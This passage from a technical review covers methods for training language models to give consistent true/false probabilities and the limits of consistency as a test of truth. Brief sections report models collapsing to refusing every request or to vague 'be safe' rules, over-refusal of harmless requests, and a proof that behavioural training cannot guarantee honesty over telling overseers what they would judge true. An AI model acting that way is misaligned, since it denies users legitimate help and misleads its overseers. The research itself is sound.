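If the model gives a statement a reading of 0.9 and its negation 0.6, the sum is 0.5 too high, and the gradients with respect to the two logit gaps are 0.09 and 0.24. Training lowers both gaps, but the negation's falls almost three times as fast because the sigmoid is steeper at 0.6 than at 0.9. The less certain reading therefore moves more, even when the other reading is the wrong one.

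If the two gaps could move independently, the readings would end up at about 0.78 and 0.22. Projection would give 0.65 and 0.35. Projection always lowers the pair's total squared error, but this training doesn't. If the statement is true, the total falls from 0.37 to 0.10. If it is false, the total rises from 0.97 to 1.22, because the only reading on the right side of 0.5 has moved to the wrong side. (In a real model the same weights produce both readings, so the movement also depends on what the two prompts have in common.)

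The squared penalty also has small gradients when the contradiction is most severe. Readings of 0.99 and 0.98 miss the rule by 0.97, but their gradients are only 0.02 and 0.04. This matters because models seem to handle negation worst when they are confident. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 per cent of correct answers to the plain question were repeated for the negated one. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

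Their remedy is a training target with two terms. On the negated question, the first requires another answer to beat the original one by a margin proportional to the original answer's lead on the plain question. The second keeps the answers to plain questions where they were. In Gemma 3 12B, this raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58 to 97 per cent on the dataset that supplied the training questions, and from 47 to 85 per cent on five others. If the only answers were Yes and No and the margin equalled the original lead, the same rule would keep a statement's reading at 0.9 and move its negation's to 0.1. This solves the problem of weak gradients but assumes that the plain reading is right.

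The logarithmic betting profit that Paleka and colleagues used to measure violations avoids the problem without favouring either reading. When it is used as a penalty, its gradient with respect to each gap between the Yes and No logits is the reading minus its repaired value. The repair averages the logits. If a statement and its negation have readings of 0.99 and 0.98, the repaired values are 0.59 and 0.41, so the gradients are 0.40 and 0.57.

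### Why the penalty alone is not enough

A model that gives 0.5 to every statement has a penalty of zero, and training can easily produce such a model. Suppose a small model ignores the word "not", so that a statement and its negation always get the same reading. The only reading that satisfies the rule is then 0.5. Moving every reading towards 0.5 may well be easier for the model than learning what "not" does.

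When Burns and colleagues trained their classifier on a model's internal activations, they added a second term to prevent this. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the loss

(s + n − 1)² + (the smaller of s and n)²

Readings of 0.5 and 0.5 now have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. The second term wouldn't work alone either, since a reading of 0 for every statement would minimize it.

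Contrast-consistent search trains only the classifier, called a probe, and doesn't change the language model. Each question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and did the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting whether the last word was "Yes" or "No".

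On ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a classifier trained on labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Swapping true and false does not change the loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

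These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Fry, Fallows and colleagues ran the method on activations from three models in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). Its accuracy was 71.1 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for randomly chosen probes. Several other losses did about as well, which suggests that the pairs mattered more than the choice of loss. They also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, a probe on one part of a model gave much more confident outputs than a probe on another part, but its accuracy was 52 per cent, while the less confident probe's was 98 per cent.

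The confidence term suits a classifier that only has to label statements true or false. It is a poor choice for training readings because it penalizes a model for giving 0.5 to a question that nobody can answer. An anchor, which scores the model on some statements whose truth is known, discourages 0.5 only on those statements.

### Training without an anchor

In August 2026, *Revealed Rationality* proposed the guaranteed betting profit as a penalty. The next month, Dragonevskiy published training experiments with this kind of penalty and gave a reason to think that ordinary training won't remove every inconsistency.

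Suppose that, among writers who either assert or deny a claim, 70 per cent of those writing in English assert it, but only 30 per cent of those writing in Russian do. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.7 in English and 0.3 in Russian. More data or a larger model wouldn't change these numbers, because they are the correct predictions. But a user's choice of language has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Pretraining never compares the two prompts, so a separate step, such as a penalty for inconsistent readings, has to do so.

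The first training experiment, E-A1, used Qwen2.5 1.5B. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned small matrices added to the network for 1,000 steps. The control runs learned the answers to questions about real things. The other runs had the same data and the same loss, plus the betting profit from two kinds of pair:

- a statement and its negation in the same format, with profit |s + n − 1| / 2
- one statement in two formats, Russian yes/no and English true/false, with profit equal to half the difference between the readings

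This penalty is half the size of the violation instead of its square. Its gradient with respect to the statement's gap has size s(1 − s)/2, so it doesn't shrink just because the violation is small, but it too is weak when the reading s is near 0 or 1.

On new statements, the median profit from negation pairs was 0.331 in the control runs and 0.003 in the runs with the penalty. The profit was 0.237 for the untrained model, so training it on facts without the penalty made it less consistent.

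Two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, doing no better than guessing on questions that gave a chain of comparisons and asked what followed from it. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every reading was 0.5. In the other, the readings were close to 0 or 1 and consistent with each other, but no longer depended on whether the statements were true. The best run had a median negation profit of 0.006 and got 85.5 per cent of new facts and 97.5 per cent of the chain questions right.

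The collapsed runs were also trained on labelled facts, since their loss included every term in the control's loss, but this evidently didn't prevent the collapse. The loss used the labelled facts to score the model's answers to ordinary questions, while the penalty applied to pairs of unlabelled statements.

### Adding an anchor

The next experiment, E-A1b, also scored the statements in the pairs. The anchor term was μ(p − t)², where μ was 0.5, p is the reading, and the target t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, such as the negation of a true statement. Statements about invented things had no target.

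Dragonevskiy tried two weights for the penalty, 0.3 with ten runs and 1.0 with four, and compared them with ten control runs. The figures for consistency are betting profits:

| | Untrained | Control | Penalty 1.0, no anchor (E-A1) | Penalty 0.3, anchor | Penalty 1.0, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| Same statement in two formats, mean | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
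| Transitivity (not trained), mean | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

With the anchor and a weight of 0.3, eight of the ten runs met the standard Dragonevskiy had set for a healthy run. Of the other two, one was clearly worse, and the other scored 84.0 per cent on chain questions, just below the required 85.

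Accuracy on new facts was 84.8 per cent with the penalty and 83.2 per cent in the control. This difference doesn't show that consistency made the model more accurate, because results within each group varied by about 3 points from run to run. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning labelled facts, which the control also did. The penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy on facts.

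Another change may explain some of the improvement attributed to the anchor. In E-A1b, Dragonevskiy also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 200 steps and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. That alone could recover a good model from a run that collapsed late. The runs with a weight of 1.0 show that the lower weight wasn't essential, but they also used this checkpoint rule.

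Transitivity improved in all ten runs, although no training pair tested it. The transitivity test used the same relations as the training pairs, such as "older than". Training on pairs of statements about a relation may therefore also improve consistency across sets of three, at least in text built from the same templates.

### Separating the anchor from the penalty

An anchor that gives a statement a target of 1 and its negation a target of 0 also teaches the model that the two should sum to 1. Some of the gain in consistency might therefore come from the anchor. To measure this, Dragonevskiy repeated the training in E-A3 with the anchor but no penalty:

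| Betting profit | Control | Anchor only | Anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same statement in two formats, mean | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone cut the negation profit by more than half, and the penalty then cut it by a factor of about 80. For the same statement in two formats, the anchor did not help, and all of the improvement came from the penalty. More labels of this kind are therefore unlikely to make a model's answers more consistent across formats.

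E-A3 also repeated the comparison on Phi-3.5 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different developer. Five of six runs were healthy, and accuracy on new facts was 82.2 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent in the control. The median negation profit fell from 0.086 to practically zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Most pairs became almost perfectly consistent, but a minority still had large violations, which the median does not show.

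Another test checked whether the model had only learned to react to one phrase. All the training pairs expressed negation with the Russian for "it is not the case that". Replacing that phrase with "it is false that" at test time raised the trained Phi model's median profit from 0.000008 to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. Most of what the model learned carried over, but the test covered only one new phrase in one language.

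### A larger model and a learned bettor

E-A2 applied the same settings to Qwen2.5 7B. The median negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, and the mean profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of halving it. But one of the four runs collapsed, with 51.3 per cent accuracy on new facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for a healthy run. The other two reached 79 to 83 per cent on facts and nearly 100 per cent on chain questions.

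Later runs suggest that the settings caused the problem, not the size of the model. Two runs lowered the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.15, two others raised the anchor's weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and all four were healthy. Two runs per setting are too few to establish the right values for a 7B model, but they hint at where to look.

E-A2 also tested a way to find inconsistencies without a list of related statements. A second, much smaller network acted as the bettor, dividing a fixed budget among eight pairs at a time. Four pairs were genuine, and four were decoys with no guaranteed profit, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The bettor's inputs were the readings and simple features such as negation words and shared vocabulary, without labels marking the genuine pairs. It learned to put 75 per cent of its budget on genuine pairs, up from about half.

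Training Qwen2.5 1.5B against this bettor worked about as well as using the known pairs. The negation profit was zero, the profit across formats was 0.041, and accuracy on facts was 83.6 per cent, but accuracy on chain questions was 73.5 per cent, the same as before training. The bettor's task was much easier than finding contradictions in ordinary writing, because the text was built from templates and most of the genuine pairs could be identified by their shared words and a "not".

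### Losses built from fixed rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari trained models to agree with a list of facts and rules that someone supplies in advance. Their first paper on these models, which they call LoCo-LMs, was *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). The loss comes from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017):

loss = −log (total probability of the combinations that the rule allows)

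The probability of a combination is a product of readings, as in the sparrow example. If A implies B, the only forbidden combination is A true and B false, so the loss is −log(1 − a(1 − b)), where a and b are the readings for A and B.

One rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. If the readings are 0.9 for "flower" and 0.4 for "mortal", the forbidden combination, a flower that is not mortal, has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the loss is −log(1 − 0.54) = 0.78. The gradients are 0.12 for the flower gap and −0.47 for the mortal gap, so training mostly raises the reading for "mortal". It also lowers the reading for "flower", because the rule holds if a daffodil is not a flower. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact that a daffodil is a flower to the rule. Both statements must then be true, and the loss becomes −log(ab), where a and b are the readings for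 "flower" and "mortal".

For a negation pair the loss is −log(s(1 − n) + (1 − s)n). Unlike the squared penalty, this loss is above zero for consistent pairs unless one reading is 1 and the other is 0. It is 0.69 for readings of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.54 for 0.7 and 0.3. It therefore discourages collapse to 0.5, but it also pushes well-calibrated readings of 0.7 and 0.3 towards certainty. This happens because multiplying the readings treats the statement and its negation as independent events that could both be true.

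The 2024 paper trained a model with 770 million parameters on facts about seven entities, then tested it on the same 12,636 facts as ConCoRD, which were about other entities. The LoCo-LM reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD and 0.81 for the model before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training facts scored 0.03, because about nine in ten facts were false and the model learned to call everything false. The rules help most when labels are scarce, and ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.97 against 0.95, when both methods could train on 75 per cent of the available facts.

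Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, then trained Llama 2 7B on different rules and tested each version on all of them:

| Trained on | F1 on facts | Implications satisfied | Negation pairs with opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication, with known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
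| All of these together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implication alone gave the model nearly perfect scores on facts and implications, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99 per cent of the time, probably because it had learned to ignore "not". Training on negation alone made the model worse at implication. The model trained on everything had the highest average score, but it scored lower on facts and implications than the model trained on implication alone.

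Training also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 52 to 62 (lower is better). The gains carried over unevenly to facts from another collection, ConceptNet. A combined version raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.72, but the share of reversed implications ("if not B, then not A") it satisfied fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

### Rewards for agreement

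Gradients can flow through a reading because it is a smooth function of the logits, but not through a written answer that another program has judged. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for such cases, to make a model's description of its own behaviour agree with what the model does.

In one test, a model learned to produce coin flips for 100 named coins with different biases and then had to state each coin's bias. For some coins, it had seen only flips, never the correct bias. Training then rewarded the model more when the bias it stated made its own flips more likely. On coins not used in this training, the match between stated and actual bias (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as after training on the true biases.

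In another test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote rules for when it would refuse a request, and copies of the model judged whether its replies followed them. Pres and colleagues could train either the rules or the behaviour. When they trained only the rules, the model refused 92 per cent of the new requests that its rules implied it should refuse, up from 36 per cent. When they trained only the behaviour, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

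You can also treat the statement's reading as a constant when computing the gradient, so that the penalty changes only the negation's reading. This makes sense if a labelled sample shows that the statements' readings are more accurate than their negations', as they may well be when the word "not" causes the inconsistency.

Self-CTRL has its own forms of collapse. A model that says it refuses every request and then does so is perfectly consistent. Without countermeasures, models also drifted towards rules such as "be safe", which are too vague for any reply to break. Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests, continued some ordinary training, and penalized drift from the original model on the side they weren't training.

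Other methods reward agreement among a model's sampled answers to one question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows why this tends to make the model always give whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. Adding a reward for variety can stop this if the reward is strong enough, and a weaker one is enough while the answers are still varied. But a reward for variety that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. In a test on competition mathematics, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of single answers.

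*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this kind of training was much more stable, with similar performance, when the majority answers came from a fixed copy of the model made before training, instead of being updated as the model changed. For readings, the equivalent is to average each pair's probabilities once, before training, and train the model towards those fixed averages. The model then can't minimize the loss by giving 0.5 to everything, unless the averages were all 0.5, but it also learns any mistakes in the averages.

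A model's readings can even be inconsistent with its own earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. Those answers gave it no new information, so its average probabilities shouldn't have changed, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers. Training on a loss computed exactly from the logits reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. This makes a model's probabilities for one question more stable over time, but doesn't address whether the model contradicts itself when asked about a statement and its negation.

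### A recipe

The loss for training readings has three parts:

loss = task loss + λ × average penalty + μ × average anchor score

The training set should include negation pairs in several wordings, and the same statements in every format and language the model will be used with. It should also include implications if consistency on them matters, because the LoCo-LM results show that training on one rule can make a model much less consistent on another. It should have as many true statements as false ones, and some pairs about invented things, with no anchor. Leaving one wording of negation, one format and one rule out of training makes it possible to test whether the model learned more than the templates.

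The penalty can't keep probability from moving to words other than Yes and No. Tracking the answer mass (the total probability of Yes and No) during training reveals this shift, and a task loss over the whole vocabulary that rewards the right answer word helps prevent it.

Dragonevskiy's weights, λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, are a reasonable start for a small model with the half-absolute penalty. For a 7B model, λ = 0.15 is a better first guess. The weights don't carry over to the squared penalty, because its gradient is larger than the half-absolute penalty's when the violation is above 0.25 and smaller when it is below. One good run is weak evidence for a setting when half the runs collapse, so it is better to run each setting with at least three or four random seeds.

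The anchor should cover the statements in the pairs and their negations, and it should apply from the first training step, because a squared anchor is nearly as weak as the penalty once readings are extreme. For a false statement with a reading of 0.98 and μ = 0.5, the squared anchor's gradient is only 0.02, while the logarithmic score's would be 0.49. The logarithmic score is therefore the better anchor if you are sure of the labels.

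For choosing a checkpoint, Dragonevskiy added up three numbers on validation data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest total:

(1 − accuracy on facts) + negation profit + profit across formats

This rule would rank a collapsed model, which gives 0.5 to everything, above the untrained 1.5B model. The collapsed model has no violations and an accuracy of about 50 per cent, for a total of 0.5, while the untrained model's test results add up to 0.78. It is safer to first discard every checkpoint whose Brier score on labelled statements is no better than a constant reading's, then compare totals. The untrained model should be among the candidates. In E-A2, the rule selected it for two of the four control runs at 7B.

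The penalty itself can't reveal a collapse, because it is close to zero in both forms. These are the signs to look for on labelled statements, half of them true:

| | Readings | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to 0.5 | nearly all close to 0.5 | unstable or about 0.5 | about 0.25 |
| Collapse to arbitrary certainty | nearly all close to 0 or 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Healthy training | varied, or extreme and mostly right | well above 0.5 | well below 0.25 |

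These are worth checking every few hundred steps, along with the readings for invented things. If those readings move towards 0 or 1 while the penalty falls, the model is becoming certain about statements on which it has no information. The remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, then lower λ or raise μ.

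## Checking that a more consistent model is also more truthful

A model can still be wrong after training that avoids collapse and removes almost every consistency violation. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon to the naked eye" and 0.4 to its negation. The nearest consistent readings are 0.7 and 0.3. The total squared error falls from 1.00 to 0.98, as it must by the theorem on repairs, but the model still rates the misconception as more likely true than false. Checking whether training has made a model more truthful therefore requires tests beyond the rules of probability.

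### Why agreement can't identify the truth

Replacing every reading p with 1 − p turns a model's right answers into wrong ones, but the negation test can't detect this change.

Other rules do catch this flip. "Vermeer painted it" implies "A Dutch artist painted it", so the first reading should not be higher than the second. Readings of 0.2 and 0.6 satisfy this rule, but the flipped readings of 0.8 and 0.4 violate it. Similarly, if the readings for three exhaustive alternatives sum to 1, the flipped readings sum to 2.

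No set of consistency rules can detect beliefs that are false but consistent. A probability distribution that assigns probability 1 to a flat Earth satisfies de Finetti's criterion for consistency. Dragonevskiy accepts that a bettor who knows only logic can't profit from a consistent flat-earther. There are 2¹⁰⁰ consistent ways to label 100 logically unrelated statements true or false, and only one is correct.

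A model is unlikely to arrive at an arbitrary fiction by accident. A faithful account of what some group believes is a more realistic danger, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what the group's members write. The views of anyone whose beliefs are consistent pass every test. So does the average of several such people on plain statements: if one gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation, and another gives 0.3 and 0.7, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. (Averaging their conditional probabilities as well can break the rule for conjunctions, so a test of that rule might expose a mixture of views. It wouldn't expose a single view.)

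In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give the example of the property "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it sum to 1, as they do for every property, so a sum of 1 can't show which property someone has measured.

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on a model's activations to give consistent answers to a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues, who introduced it, expected few features in a language model other than truth to be consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method's loss does not itself favor truth over other features. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives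 the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The paper also showed that replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p on selected questions can turn any probe into one that gives any other set of answers. The loss stays the same once a small asymmetry in the original formula is corrected.

These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Which solution training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimizer, so we need experiments to find out.

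### What methods without labels find instead

Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. With ordinary prompts, probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classified the reviews well. With the extra word, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two methods that ignore consistency, one based on the main direction of variation and one on clustering, separated the prompts by the added word instead. Whether contrast-consistent search did the same depended on its random starting point, and many runs identified the added word perfectly.

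A more natural distraction also misled the probes. When the prompt mentioned that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but the worked examples showed her always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search runs then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods were mostly still accurate in this test. Farquhar and colleagues admit that in the first Alice test, the probe could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

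Levinstein and Herrmann found an even clearer failure with simple facts and their negations. Their probes on LLaMA 30B reached a very low loss, but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. At two of the three layers tested, the probes gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.97 or 0.99, and negated statements 0.04 or 0.01. They had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation to prevent this.

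All of these were probes on older models. A Yes/No reading has an advantage over them because the word "Yes" already has a meaning, but readings can also track something other than the truth. The labels that Canavan and colleagues obtained by repeated prompting matched speakers' political leanings better than they matched the facts.

Readings also change with the surrounding text, even when that text is irrelevant. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) includes a reading from the tokens "correct" and "incorrect" among its measures. For Llama 2 7B on school science questions, the average reading for an answer was 0.50 with no other information, and it moved sensibly to 0.61 after supporting facts and 0.38 after contradicting facts. But replacing the facts with random characters moved the reading 96 per cent as far as the real facts did, ignoring direction,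 and unrelated facts moved it 90 per cent as far. On descriptions of pictures, irrelevant text had a larger effect than relevant text. Probes trained with relevant facts in the prompt did better, though on the science questions irrelevant text still had roughly half the effect of relevant facts.

A negation test won't detect this if the same stray text precedes both questions. Suppose the text raises a statement's reading from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers its negation's from 0.5 to 0.4. The two readings sum to 1 with or without the text.

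### Two authors who disagree

Some of this sensitivity to context is what pretraining asks for. Dragonevskiy proves it for a corpus by two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a claim, the other always denies it, and each is consistent. Their styles differ, but not perfectly: a text in style 1 comes from author 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and a text in style 2 comes from author 1 with probability (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A perfect predictor of this corpus therefore has the readings

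style 1: (1 + ρ)/2

style 2: (1 − ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.4 these are 0.7 and 0.3, as in the earlier example of English and Russian writers. Within each style, the probabilities of the claim and its negation sum to 1, so a test in a single format detects no inconsistency. But a bettor can guarantee a profit of ρ by betting across styles (or half that on the scale used for Dragonevskiy's experiments).

More data doesn't help. A larger model may even be less consistent, because a model too weak to tell the styles apart would give a probability of 0.5 in both, which is consistent.

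Every reading would be the same if author 2 were right instead of author 1, because the calculation doesn't use whether the statement is true. Forcing the two styles to agree doesn't change this, since the average, 0.5, is just the share of texts by author 1. If nine authors in ten repeated a myth, the same averaging over texts would give the myth a probability of 0.9.

One objection is that the predictor is not making a mistake by using style, because style is evidence about the author and ignoring evidence is irrational. Levinstein and Herrmann mention a similar dispute about people, whose answers change with the framing of a question. Some economists reply that people may have learned something from the framing.

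Dragonevskiy accepts the objection as it applies to the corpus, but answers that a user's choice of language is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Readings should match only across changes that the people deploying the model have declared irrelevant.

Training the model to ignore the language of a question works, but training it to ignore the style of a document can lower its accuracy. Suppose the statements to be judged come from laboratory reports and chain emails. Style is then evidence about the truth, because laboratory reports are more often right. It is better to keep this evidence by naming the source in the prompt and to require agreement only between wordings of the question.

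It is less certain that the theorem explains the disagreements in real models. Dragonevskiy found large differences between Russian and English formats, as the theorem predicts, but cautioned that noticing this match afterwards does not test the theorem. The same differences could arise because a model is weaker in Russian.

### What could favour the truth

The argument against consistency holds only if nothing else favors true answers over equally consistent false ones. In practice something usually does, because ordinary pretrained models lean toward the truth on most subjects. Farquhar and colleagues' probes did well on ordinary prompts, and Wen and colleagues' label search recovered when it started from deliberately wrong labels. A plausible reason for this lean is that people who are right about something tend to write the same thing, while mistakes are more varied.

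This reply holds only if the model's readings on the subject are right on average. Otherwise, making the model more consistent spreads the error to more wordings. For example, a model might accept a misconception in three wordings, with a reading of 0.8 for each, and reject it in a fourth, with a reading of 0.2. If all four readings move to their average of 0.65, the model accepts the misconception in every wording.

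Labels are a more direct remedy. A single labelled anchor distinguishes the truth from its mirror image, in which every answer is flipped. But an anchor can distinguish two patterns only if they give different answers for it. Levinstein and Herrmann list patterns that would fit most labelled data almost as well as truth does, such as "true and easily verified online", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "accepted by the scientific community". Suppose popular belief matches the truth on 95 per cent of the statements. Twenty randomly chosen anchors then have a 36 per cent chance of including no case where the two differ, and 100 anchors would include about five. Deliberately choosing misconceptions as anchors is far more efficient.

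What a probe learns from labelled statements also has to carry over to new forms of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements from several subjects, and these classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy. On negated versions of such facts, accuracy was 37 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

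The hardest cases are statements that nobody can check, because they can't be used as anchors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but have no record of whether the sun was shining. One possible system always gives its best estimate. Another gives whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgments are correct throughout training, both systems get perfect scores, so the feedback doesn't favour the first, honest system. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system. Such training may still produce one, but in practice anchors work only if the model generalizes from checkable statements to uncheckable ones as its developers intended.

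### Separating "someone said X" from "X"

A more ambitious reply is to change what the model learns from. The Scientist AI proposal, from the research organization LawZero, is for a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out its aim, which is to predict whether X is true and not whether someone would say X. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the training would work:

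1. Rewrite the training data so that most text becomes a record of who said what. A line from a flat-earth website becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim.
2. Reserve plain statements for direct measurements, the output of programs that were actually run, and proven results.
3. Whenever someone claims X, include "X is true" among the possible explanations of why they said it, and have the model estimate its probability.
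4. Train the model toward the Bayesian posterior, the single set of probabilities that follows from a starting distribution and all the data. The loss also penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities.

In the example of the two authors, the differing texts would become facts about what each author wrote, and a question about the claim would no longer be about how a text continues. Suppose author 1 has been right on 90 per cent of the claims that could be checked and author 2 on 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. If author 1 asserts a new claim, author 2 denies it and the starting odds are even, the odds that the claim is true are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) = 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. This probability is the same whatever language the question is in.

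If the data in this example contained only who said what, they would fit equally well with a mirror-image account in which every fact is flipped, author 1 is right 10 per cent of the time and author 2 is right 40 per cent of the time. The new claim would then have a probability of 0.14. Ruling out this account requires either directly observed facts or a starting assumption that people are more often right than wrong. The Scientist AI therefore relies on anchors too, but it uses them to learn how far to trust each source, so each anchor should help it assess more claims.

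Bengio and colleagues say two further assumptions need testing. The first is that facts explain what people write more simply than the alternatives do. This seems safe to assume about the boiling point of water, but less safe for political claims, where group loyalty may explain the text just as well. The second is that a model that has seen plain factual statements mainly in science and mathematics will interpret them correctly elsewhere. The data must also be informative enough, because otherwise even honest probabilities can be wrong.

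The 2026 paper is theoretical and presents no trained system. It gives requirements for the rewriting step but no algorithm, and the predictor would not start from an existing language model, so the proposal offers little immediate help to someone trying to fix a model they already have. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to report what it knows, and Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility result applies to the Scientist AI.

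Consistency is the easiest part of this goal to test. If the training worked, asking the model directly for a probability would give the same answer as averaging over possible explanations. Potash designed the tests of total probability described earlier to see whether current models have this property without such training. The best models nearly do, at least for questions about short sets of records. That is encouraging for the scheme, but a model could pass those tests and still rely on the wrong sources.

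### Whether the gains carry over

Better scores on one aspect of reasoning are weak evidence of better scores on another. In exploratory experiments, researchers trained language models on several measures of truth-seeking, such as avoiding confirmation bias or being willing to reach awkward conclusions, and then tested them on measures and subjects outside the training. The training was useless or harmful in about half of these tests, and training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. The researchers also tried regenerating each answer with the model's other answers in the prompt, which favours answers that fit together. The improvement they reported was that the model became less concerned with what is acceptable to say.

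Making a model's answer consistent with a rule can still make it more accurate. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a patient's record, read the probability of diabetes from the logits, then revealed the rest of the record and read the probability again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information. It also predicted the diagnosis less well than the value computed by Bayes' rule from the model's other probabilities.

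Consistent readings are of limited use if the model acts on something else. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's views, because the uncle follows his own views when he buys shares. Likewise, a reading that doesn't match a model's behaviour isn't the model's view, even if it is accurate.

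Pal and colleagues tested this by asking the same seven models to bet on open forecasting questions. The models bet on the side implied by their own probabilities at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT-4o models often did so less than half the time. Good calibration didn't predict better agreement between bets and probabilities. However, the models learned the market's price only when they placed the bet, so some may have reasonably changed their estimates before betting.

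Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences over outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and diagnoses ten of them as ill. If most of those ten really are ill, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found such omitted information in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical datasets. The amount was often small, and in nine combinations knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 5 per cent. The models that did best on this and related tests of decisions weren't always the ones that best satisfied the law of total probability, which suggests that the two properties are separate.

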